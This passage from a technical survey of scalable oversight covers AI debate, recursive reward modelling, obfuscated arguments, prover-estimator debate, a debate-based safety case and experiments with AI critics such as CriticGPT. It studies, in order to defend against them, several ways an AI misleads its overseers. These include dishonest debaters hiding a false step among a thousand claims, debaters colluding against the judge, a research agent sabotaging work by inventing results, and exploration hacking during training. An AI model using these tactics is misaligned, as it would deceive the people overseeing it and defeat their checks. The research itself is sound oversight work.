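For one critic to be enough, H has to give the right result for every critique. If the patch is bad, some objection must lead the manager to reject it. This is fairly easy because the critic can name the flaw and an engineer can reproduce it. If the patch is good, H must return yes for every possible objection, including invented ones. The manager fails this condition if she believes the false claim that two customers could receive the same identifier. She then rejects a good patch, and the agent that wrote it cannot prevent this.

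The remedy is another step:

∃x ∀y ∃z H(q, x, y, z).

Here z is a reply to the objection. It might point to the line that makes each identifier a long random number, and to a calculation showing how unlikely a repeat is. The process can stop if the manager can judge that reply. If a misleading reply could fool her too, a critic needs to attack the reply in a further step. The process therefore needs as many steps as it takes to reach something she can judge correctly.

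The formulas also show why a critic that only seeks approval adds so little. If the critic is rewarded when the manager approves, it chooses y for the same purpose as the agent chose x, and the formula becomes ∃x ∃y H(q, x, y). Two consecutive uses of "there is" are equivalent to one, because the patch and the praise together are just a longer submission that the agent could have written itself. The false sentence about load testing is an example of such praise, and exposing it requires a model with the opposite aim.

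### Training methods arranged by level

The *polynomial hierarchy* is a sequence of classes of problems with more and more alternations between ∃ and ∀. Level 0 is P, level 1 is NP, and each further alternation adds a level. Saunders and colleagues use it to classify training methods by what people have to provide.

| Training method | What people provide | What training encourages | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
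| Imitation | Examples of the task | Doing the task as people do | 0 |
| RLHF | Evaluations of actions | Actions in which people find no flaws | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Evaluations of critiques | Actions that attract no critique people consider valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Evaluations of critiques, and of actions with a critic's help | Actions in which people find no flaws, even with a critic's help | 2 |
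| Repeated refinement | Improved versions of actions | Actions that people can't improve | 0 |

Refinement is on level 0 because people have to write the better answer themselves. Saunders and colleagues expect it to become less useful as models grow more capable. For level 3, they would train a model to critique critiques, then have people evaluate its comments. More generally, they place both n-step debate and n-step recursive reward modelling on level n.

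Leike and colleagues show how the recursive version fits the formula ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). A₂ proposes an action x, and A₁ responds with assistance y. The person's judgement of how good the assistance is, given the action, trains A₁, and their judgement of how good the action is, given the assistance, trains A₂.

The two methods on level 2, debate and recursive reward modelling, treat trivial critiques differently, though their formulas don't show it. In the simplest two-step debate, as Saunders and colleagues describe it, an action counts as good if and only if the critique isn't helpful. One accurate complaint about a badly named variable could therefore make an excellent patch count as bad, unless the judge also considers how serious the complaint is. In recursive reward modelling, the person can read several critiques, ignore the trivial ones and then rate the patch. Saunders and colleagues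 think debate could be harder to get working at first, because it needs a more robust way of judging critiques.

### The PSPACE theorem

If the number of steps can grow with the size of the question, debate goes beyond every fixed level of the hierarchy. Irving and colleagues prove that it reaches a class called *PSPACE*, which contains the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size, however long the computation takes.

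**Theorem.** For any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and a debate with polynomially many steps such that perfect play gives the right answer.

The proof starts from a known result. Every yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to asking whether some formula

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true, where H is fast and the number of steps is polynomial. Let Alice choose the values that follow ∃ and Bob the values that follow ∀. If the formula is true, Alice can always make a choice that leads to a win, whatever Bob does. If it's false, Bob can always prevent this. So when both play perfectly, the winner's identity gives the answer, and the judge only has to calculate H once at the end.

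A computation with limited memory can still take an enormous number of steps, but debate can check it by repeatedly cutting the dispute in half. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so unless it repeats itself forever, it finishes within 2ᵐ steps. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through and at the end. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. A computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds.

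Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range, and Alice's two numbers have to add up to seven. Alice says four for 0 to 7, which is correct, and three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob picks the upper half. Alice says one for 8 to 11 and two for 12 to 15, so Bob picks 12 to 15. Alice says one for 12 and 13, and one for 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and declares Bob the winner.

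The judge added a few small numbers and tested one number, without counting the primes. Doubling the range adds only one round. If Alice had honestly said six at the start, Bob would have had no error to challenge.

Irving and colleagues compare debate with *amplification*, in which a person breaks a question into smaller questions, an AI answers them, and the person combines the answers. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification. Debate and amplification have similar power in theory because computer scientists can define PSPACE through either games of polynomial length, which correspond to debate, or recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification.

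### How little the judge can read

A judge might spend as much time reading a long debate as working on the original problem. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how many bits of the debate and the original input the judge has to inspect.

Their main method is *cross-examination*. Take a computation made of s simple operations, each with two inputs and one output, all of them yes or no. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts the whole computation or names one operation whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then reads three more bits from Alice's record: the two inputs and the output of that operation. The total is

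log₂(s) + 3.

For a computation with just over a million operations, that's 23 bits. The judge doesn't need to know why Alice made the mistake or whether there are others.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, where n is the size of the input. This means the number of bits grows no faster than some multiple of the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds only a small fixed amount. The bound can't be much lower, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on every part of the input.

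Debate reduces the work only for the judge. Alice still has to write out a million results, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The theory assumes that both have unlimited ability, but in practice an honest debater may know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step.

A bit is also an odd unit of human effort. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts questions instead. It represents human judgement as an *oracle*, a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1, and aims to solve hard problems with as few questions as possible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses an oracle, and breaks a plan written in ordinary language into individual steps. The number of questions is closer to what a company pays for when its engineers settle a dispute, though a single question about a payment system can take an afternoon.

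### What the theorems leave out

Irving and colleagues offer both the PSPACE theorem and their comparison with P and NP only as analogies. No realistic AI will be able to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem is useful because it shows that a weak judge doesn't have to limit what people can get from strong models. In principle, the only limits are the models themselves and people's ability to train them.

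Unlike H, a manager gets tired and misreads things. Her average accuracy may understate the danger, because a dishonest debater will try to steer the dispute towards the questions she tends to get wrong.

The theorem also assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly perfectly will be nearly honest, sometimes missing an argument but not trying to mislead. They admit that this is "far from a solid argument". Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies because neither ever tells one, and then one could start lying and win for a while.

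Randomness causes another difficulty for debate. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether the payment service will cope with a sale, and Alice supports a forecast with a simulation in which customers arrive at random. She could choose the supposedly random arrivals so that each minute looks plausible but the day as a whole is absurdly quiet. Repeatedly halving the day wouldn't help Bob, because every minute would pass inspection. Irving and colleagues leave open how a debate should handle this.

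Recursive reward modelling has similar limits. In his talk, Leike noted that many computable problems lie outside the polynomial hierarchy, and he thought it very plausible that many real tasks lie beyond any number of levels.

### The payment patch under both protocols

The patch fixes the double charges, but the critic's praise includes a false statement that engineers have tested it under heavy load.

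Under recursive reward modelling, the company first trains A₁ to find and quote test records. This is level-one work, since an engineer can open the same records and see whether A₁ misquoted or missed anything. The company then trains the critic, A₂, to comment on patches. The engineers who rate its critiques ask A₁ for the record behind every statement about testing. When a critique contains the false sentence, A₁ returns a list of the tests run on that patch, none of which used more than ordinary traffic. The engineers mark the critique down, even though its verdict on the patch is right. Over many such ratings, the critic learns that unsupported statements about tests lower its reward.

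Finally, the coding agent, A₃, submits patches to the manager, who judges them with the critic's help. If the false sentence still appears, she can ask A₁ about it herself. She approves the patch but has it installed after the sale.

This works only if someone asks about tests. If the engineers' checklist covers the code but not the statements about testing, A₁ never receives the question and the sentence passes every level. The sentence would also pass if A₁ confused this patch with another one that engineers had tested properly.

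In a debate, the manager asks whether to install the patch tonight. Alice says yes, because it stops the double charges and engineers have tested it under heavy load. Bob agrees that it stops the double charges but says the company should wait, because nobody has tested it under heavy load. Alice points to a test from last week. Bob shows the manager the line in the test's record that gives the number of payments per minute, which is the number for an ordinary day. The manager decides in Bob's favor after reading only that line.

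Bob needs a record that Alice can't forge. Irving and colleagues likewise argue that debating whether a coin came up heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

The result could be different if the question were only whether the patch stops the double charges and the company assigned Bob the answer "no", as many experiments would. Bob could still expose the false sentence, but the manager might then reject a patch that works. Or she might correctly decide that the patch works and declare Alice the winner, which would reward the false sentence. The original rules avoid this because Bob is free to agree that the patch works. Irving and colleagues also suggest telling judges to punish misleading statements that an opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to answer the original question. Whether debate discourages misleading praise of a good action therefore depends heavily on what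 the judge rewards.

### Incentives, effort and agreement

In recursive reward modelling, each assistant earns reward for giving help that people rate highly, and the level below helps people do the rating. A₁ gets no specific reward for showing that the critic is wrong, so someone has to decide that A₁ should check the critic and which points it should check. In a debate, Bob gains whenever Alice's statement fails, so the manager doesn't need to think of the load test herself. This is debate's clearest advantage when a critique is misleading in a way that nobody expected.

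The difference also affects the number of steps. Suppose the manager wants the best of 1,000 patches and can reliably compare two at a time. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if it exists, so the manager needs only one comparison. A recursive procedure that compares patches in pairs, then compares the winners, needs ten rounds. If each comparison were right 95% of the time independently, the best patch would survive all ten only about 60% of the time. Irving and colleagues note that debate loses this advantage if the recursive method also trains the questioning model to work against the answering model.

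The recursive method gives more detailed feedback than debate. People rate the assistants' work at every level, so developers can see that A₁ is reliable and the critic isn't. A debate produces a single verdict on the whole exchange, so when Bob loses, the verdict alone doesn't show whether Alice was right or Bob argued badly. Rating every level takes more human time, while a debate judge may only have to settle one disputed point. Both methods can save time by using a reward model.

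The manager learns least when all the AIs agree. In the recursive scheme, the critic may approve the patch because it is good, or because the critic and the coding agent share a blind spot. A shared blind spot is especially likely if they are copies of the same model, which Leike and colleagues allow. In a debate, agreement is a little more informative because Bob gave up a chance to win by not objecting, but Bob can't object to a flaw that it also missed.

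The debaters might also agree on purpose. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then support each other's lies. In a zero-sum game, a debater always gains by breaking such a pact. That protects the manager from debaters who care about winning the current debate. Engels and colleagues caution that advanced systems might still work together to deceive the judge, and their 51.7% estimate for debate assumes they won't.

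## Arguments that the honest side cannot refute

Debate exposes a false argument only if the opponent can find the flaw. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters can often avoid exposure with an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a faulty step neither side can locate. This is the main theoretical objection to debate, and it also affects recursive evaluation.

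### How the problem appeared

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of judges who had each got at least one much easier physics problem wrong. The researchers changed the rules to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used. When debaters avoided precise answers, they made both sides state explicit claims. When debaters changed what a word meant halfway through, they let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement, which exposed contradictions. The researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

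To build an argument that the honest side cannot refute, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, then defend each of these two points in the same way.

Suppose Alice wants to defend F, which is false, and picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, her first claim is wrong, and if A is true, her second claim is wrong. She can split each claim again to get four, exactly one of which is wrong. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and only one is wrong.

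Bob can know that the conclusion is false without knowing where the error is. RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, and a quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. If Alice argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To keep picking the false one as Alice divides the range further, he would have to factor the number, which nobody has a practical way to do.

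Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind his test. They saw no such difference in the physics debates, where the honest arguments were also long and complicated, with about 30 steps and less than half of each argument written out. An expert might also recognise a wrong answer from experience with many similar problems, but that experience doesn't help to find the error in an argument that divides the problem up in an unfamiliar way.

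### One bad step in 1,000

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 100 different steps raises that to 10%, and the judge would need to check 950 to reach 95%.

Someone who checks 100 steps of a much longer argument and finds no error learns very little about whether it is sound. If she initially thinks a sound argument and one with a single bad step are equally likely, the check raises her confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 53%.

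Bob can say there must be an error somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't name the bad step, obfuscated arguments win, but siding with Bob in those cases makes long arguments lose even when they are correct. The first rule is disastrous for training because it rewards Alice for the false argument in about 999 debates out of 1,000.

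The problem is much smaller when a conclusion doesn't depend on every step. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong to overturn it, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a bad step in any argument that fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough or robust enough for random checks to work. They believe many important decisions can't be justified with such arguments.

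### Recursive evaluation and misleading praise

Recursive evaluation can fail in the same way without anyone trying to deceive the judge. The person may divide an evaluation into smaller questions that include some the assistant can't answer. The researchers explain in the discussion of their post that people can't always tell such a division from a good one without working through the whole tree of questions. Even if an assistant has an independent 99.9% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, the chance that all the answers are right is only 37%.

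In the payment example, Bob refuted the false claim about load testing with one line from a test record. Alice could instead estimate the capacity of 1,000 parts of the system and argue that the patch will cope with the sale because each part has enough. One of her estimates is wrong. Bob has seen many similar services slow down and is confident that this one will too, but he can't say which estimate is wrong.

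The manager checks a few estimates, finds nothing wrong and installs the patch. The patch fixes the double charges, so Alice's praise is partly right. But the rebuttal did not expose the misleading part of her praise, and the manager may trust that part more than if nobody had challenged it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One response is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves results about this approach. It treats a task as a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which need human judgement. The debaters predict what people would say at those steps, and the judge can ask real people.

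The simplest version uses the cross-examination method described earlier, so the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, asking a person if necessary.

*Doubly efficient* means the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs much less. If each question put to a person has length l, the honest debater's work grows as O(T log T) and the judge's as O(l log T). The number of human judgements is O(1), so it doesn't grow with the task. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

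Alice can no longer simply claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X. She would have to write out the search for factors, which would take far too many steps. If she writes out 1,000 steps, Bob can check them all and find the one that people would reject.

People don't always agree, so a second version treats human judgement as random. At each step, Alice states the probability p that the result is yes. She and Bob each choose a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and record yes if it is no greater than p. Neither can control the outcome alone, so this also prevents Alice from choosing supposedly random customer arrivals to make the day of the sale look quiet. If Bob thinks p is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge compares p with people's answers.

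For example, Alice might review studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in its method. Bob objects, and the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

This version requires the task to be *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that if the probabilities of people's answers change by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ. The judge then needs O(K²) human judgements, and the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate can raise that rate. The method saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

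The number of judgements can be enormous even if it doesn't grow with the task. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192d² log 100 answers when Bob objects, where d is 150K rounded up. With K = 1, that is about 20 million answers, so nobody could run the protocol as written with human raters. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a protocol that needs fewer answers may exist.

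The other large burden is having to write everything out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a programmer who would have to document how and why every piece of code works. The explainer *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach an answer by a short route while the version that people can judge is too long to produce. Doubly-efficient debate therefore solves the problem by leaving out the very long arguments that the original theory was meant to cover.

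### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, the same three researchers proposed a protocol in which no one writes out the whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes Alice the *prover*, who divides a claim into subclaims, and Bob the *estimator*, who assigns each one a probability and no longer has to find the bad step.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
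2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then offers q subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A computer draws one combination at random using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with that subclaim as the question.
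6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Leaving aside a weight that increases from round to round, Alice's reward in each round is

a(z − p).

At the start, Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. She later receives a(z − p), where p is Bob's earlier probability, and Bob receives the opposite reward. The value of a is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The value of z is 1 if the draw or the person gives the answer yes and 0 otherwise. Suppose Bob first says 70%, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 40%. If Alice called his first estimate too high, she gains 0.3 on average.

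In the 1,000-step example, Alice might divide her argument into ten parts, each part into ten smaller parts, and each of those into ten steps. Bob knows that exactly one step is wrong but not which, so he gives each of the ten parts a 10% chance of containing the error, each smaller part a 1% chance, and each step a 0.1% chance. These estimates are consistent, so Alice has no inconsistency to exploit.

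The last step is usually correct when a person judges it. Bob gave it a 99.9% chance of being correct, so Alice gains only 0.001 by calling that too low. In the one case in 1,000 where she has picked the bad step, she loses 0.999, so her average gain is zero. Under the older rules, she would have won almost every time.

But a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities for a correct 1,000-step argument. An honest Alice would then gain 0.001 every time, hardly better than the liar's average of zero. The protocol's guarantee for honest provers therefore requires *stability*.

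An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold even if errors in the subclaims are correlated. If any one of ten subclaims can overturn the conclusion, ρ is 10. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

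The researchers prove two main results for a debate with d levels:

- If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to c/ρ^(d+1) + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a small allowance for error.

Alice therefore earns less if she often answers wrongly. The second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. In the payment example, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's capacity estimates. Alice does better with several independent pieces of evidence, such as real load tests, so that one mistake doesn't overturn the conclusion.

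The researchers also prove that at an equilibrium where Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For three levels, ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers, but only under strict conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim for all but at most one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to failures of stability.

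Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but exceeds a billion for ten. The proof also builds Bob with a procedure that would need the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find one.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the mistake. The corrected version, dated July 2026, lists them as authors.

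### Results from 2026

The prover-estimator guarantees hold on average over many questions, and the researchers suspected this was unavoidable. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol with worst-case guarantees for the same class of stable problems. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* in this protocol, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do better on any individual problem without further assumptions about the structure of human judgements. Better rules alone are therefore unlikely to remove the need for stability.

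If a conclusion can withstand a few wrong human judgements, the judge may not need a second AI. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. In one of their protocols, a single AI commits to its answers by sending short checksums, and the judge then checks a few of the answers. The protocol works if the conclusion stays the same when a small share ε of the human judgements are wrong. The number of judgements needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

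Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-AI protocol of this kind works for every task. If a task's conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the judge would have to check them all. Doubly-efficient debate can still handle such a task, as long as Alice can write out every step and Bob can find any mistake. A second AI therefore helps most with fragile arguments that are short enough to write out in full.

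Whether real tasks are robust enough is mostly untested. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a method that returns an AI to a saved state before each question. The test used 50 images of handwritten digits chosen because their computations were robust, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't show that other images or more complex tasks would qualify.

### When people make the same mistake

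These theorems use human judgement as the standard of truth. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many training debates, but a mistake that most people make rewards whichever debater exploits it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras left open whether debate could work when people give wrong answers to some questions. Chen and colleagues designed protocols that tolerate a small share of wrong answers. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which doesn't help if most of them share a bias.

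In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving separates this problem from the debate itself. He writes M(H) for the full procedure that consults a human judge, H. Even if a debate protocol reproduced the results of M(H) perfectly, developers would still have to show that M(H) is safe when people are systematically wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests part of this by examining whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage when the correct answer is known.

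*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that training concentrates an AI's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. A post with the same title adds that debate and recursive reward modelling have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that may share an error. For example, ten analyses predicting that the payment service will cope with the sale are much weaker evidence if they all use the same faulty traffic forecast, and a person who judges only one of them may never notice that they share it.

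### A safety case based on debate

In a *safety case*, developers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by inventing results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. Their case rests on four claims:

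1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game close to the best possible way.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share small.
4. So few mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theorems mainly support the second claim. Buhl and colleagues imagine an ideal procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has people judge them all. This procedure would take far too much work, so the developers must show that debate gives nearly the same results. Obfuscated arguments would make this step fail, and the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent them.

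The developers must also show that the ideal procedure usually gives true answers, even when its inputs change slightly. This requires stability and judges without large systematic errors. The researchers weren't sure how to support the stability assumption, so they left its evidence box blank. They also note that a prover could use the same word in different senses across subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim might miss the change.

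The first claim could also fail because of *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain successful strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to look for this but say they don't know how to rule it out reliably.

The fourth claim limits where the safety case applies. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a session and 0.1% are bad, developers should expect about two bad actions. That may be acceptable if sabotage requires 20 bad actions, but not if one is enough. One may be enough in the case of the manager who installs an untested patch just before a major sale.

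Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally as attempts to justify systems after they have been built. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

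## Experiments with AI critics and with critiques of critiques

The theorems assume debaters with ideal abilities and a judge who answers simple questions correctly. Experiments measure how much actual AI critics help people. The earliest large experiments gave people a single critic with no opponent, and a later one also had people and models judge the critiques.

### A critic for summaries

In an early test of this kind at OpenAI in 2022, Saunders and colleagues used human examples to train a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. The same model did both, so the critic and the summariser were equally capable.

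Hired raters then listed every flaw they could find in a summary of a story or article. They saw three kinds of summary, each with and without the critic's help, which made six conditions. The model wrote the first kind. A person wrote the second kind honestly and the third with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot.

In the assisted conditions, the model wrote eight critiques of each summary. The raters saw these with duplicates removed, sorted by predicted helpfulness. They could copy a critique with one click and then edit it. Six raters worked on each summary, one per condition, with no time limit.

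Raters who had help from AI critiques found about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. They edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. When the model had written the summary, they found at least one flaw in 78% of cases with help and 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often something the summary had left out, but the number of serious flaws also rose.

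Gullible raters would produce much the same figures, since believing an invented flaw also lowers the rating. The deliberately flawed summaries are better evidence because their writers had recorded what was wrong. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time when they were shown eight critiques and 27% of the time without them. That is a large improvement, though raters with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

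The people who wrote those summaries judged 71% of the objections valid when raters had help and 73% when they didn't. But raters with help raised more objections, so they also raised more invalid ones. Valid objections per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39. Every one of these summaries had a flaw. The study couldn't measure how often raters raised invalid objections to flawless summaries, because nobody had an independent record of which honest summaries were flawless.

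The experiment measured how well people find flaws, not how well they judge answers overall. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques helped raters choose the better of two answers, using the combined judgement of five unassisted people as ground truth. Critiques written by people made a single rater's choices more accurate. The model's critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped that earlier experiment because it needed much more data.

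The task was also fairly easy. Raters needed about ten minutes at most, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the results might not apply to work that people struggle to evaluate.

### Flaws a model detects but doesn't explain

The same team measured the gap between detecting a flaw and stating it. The model wrote two answers to a question, and the researchers compared three ways of picking one:

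- **No selection:** take either answer.
- **Detection:** take the answer that the model scores as less likely to contain a flaw.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both answers and a person rate how serious each valid criticism is, then take the answer with the less serious one.

If detection picks better answers than critique does, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques don't convey. This happened with summaries. The gap was about the same size for all five models tested, so it didn't shrink as models became more capable. When a person saw eight critiques of each answer instead of one, they chose better answers but still seemed to fall short of detection.

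Detection also did better on the formulas of yes-or-no variables, where a computer could supply the ground truth. Critique did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions. One likely reason is that the critique method, unlike detection, includes a check on whether each criticism is valid, so a model can guess at a flaw without being penalized if the guess is wrong.

The ground truth for summaries was again human judgement, and the main experiment had shown that unaided people miss many flaws. Saunders and colleagues call this a large caveat, especially if people consistently miss the same kinds of flaw.

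### When the best critique was a poor guide

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques could replace direct judgement in the two-step debate described earlier, where an answer counts as good only if its critique isn't helpful. They used pairs of summaries, one honest and one deliberately misleading, so the ground truth didn't depend on anyone finding the flaw.

The test compared two scores for each summary. The first was the model's direct estimate of whether the summary had a flaw. For the second, the model wrote N critiques, which were ranked by a helpfulness score, and the summary received the score of its best critique. A good scoring method should give the misleading summary the higher score.

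The second method improved with more critiques but never separated the pairs as well as direct detection. Its accuracy appeared to level off below the detector's, so generating even more critiques probably wouldn't have closed the gap. The researchers concluded that, on this task, a naive two-step debate would work less well than ordinary training from human feedback.

Two randomly chosen examples from elsewhere in the study suggest why. One summary contained the word "principals" where it should have said "principles", and every critique the model wrote was about that spelling. The best of them scored 0.73 for helpfulness. Another summary said that a city was using a navy hospital ship to move people away from coronavirus hotspots, a claim that wasn't in the article. The critique that pointed this out scored 0.78, hardly more than the spelling correction. A complaint about an irrelevant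 last sentence scored 0.89.

Saunders and colleagues give several reasons not to read the result as a verdict on debate:

- The helpfulness score may favour trivial complaints, so a score for severity would probably do better.
- Larger models might change the result.
- The human labels used to train the detector may have contained mostly careless mistakes, which average out with enough data. Debate should help more on tasks where people are misled in the same direction every time, because people may judge critiques with less bias than they judge answers.

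They suggest repeating the test on a puzzle of the form ∃x ∀y, where a model could easily learn to judge a critique but would struggle to learn to detect a flaw directly. No person judged the critiques in this test either. A model's prediction of human ratings was used instead, so a careful person who could weigh the complaints might have done better.

### OpenAI's code critic

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family of models. It quotes passages from a program and comments on the problems in each. Unlike the 2022 critic, it learned by reinforcement learning, mostly from programs with known bugs:

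1. A contractor takes a program that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes it, as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program, already knowing what the bug is.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and training then raises the critic's expected score.

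The inserted bug gives contractors something definite to look for when they rate a critique. Without it, they may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critique has missed something important. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse in automated tests.

When reviewing a program, the full system generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

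reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages.

A larger λ favours longer critiques. These catch more bugs but also contain more false and trivial complaints.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. For naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time in blind comparisons. For inserted bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique more than 80% of the time, and it caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers think the human reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, but also because some bugs were hard and the reviewers sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

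Raters' preferences are a weak measure of whether a critique is right. Raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, although they agreed more when they had a description of a known bug, as they did in these comparisons.

### Invented bugs

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints less often than ChatGPT did, but much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high".

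One published critique by CriticGPT contains both true and exaggerated complaints. The program under review was supposed to open files only from a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass the check. It then criticised the program for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else. A judge who confirms the security flaw may be more inclined to believe the next complaint.

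The models that reported more nonexistent bugs were also more likely to catch real ones. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with λ, but they didn't know which setting would produce the best training data. Finding out would have required collecting feedback and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

In another condition, contractors started with a critique from CriticGPT and could edit it. They often deleted comments or left them unchanged, and less often added new ones. The edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than critiques by people working alone. They were much more thorough than the human-only critiques, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's.

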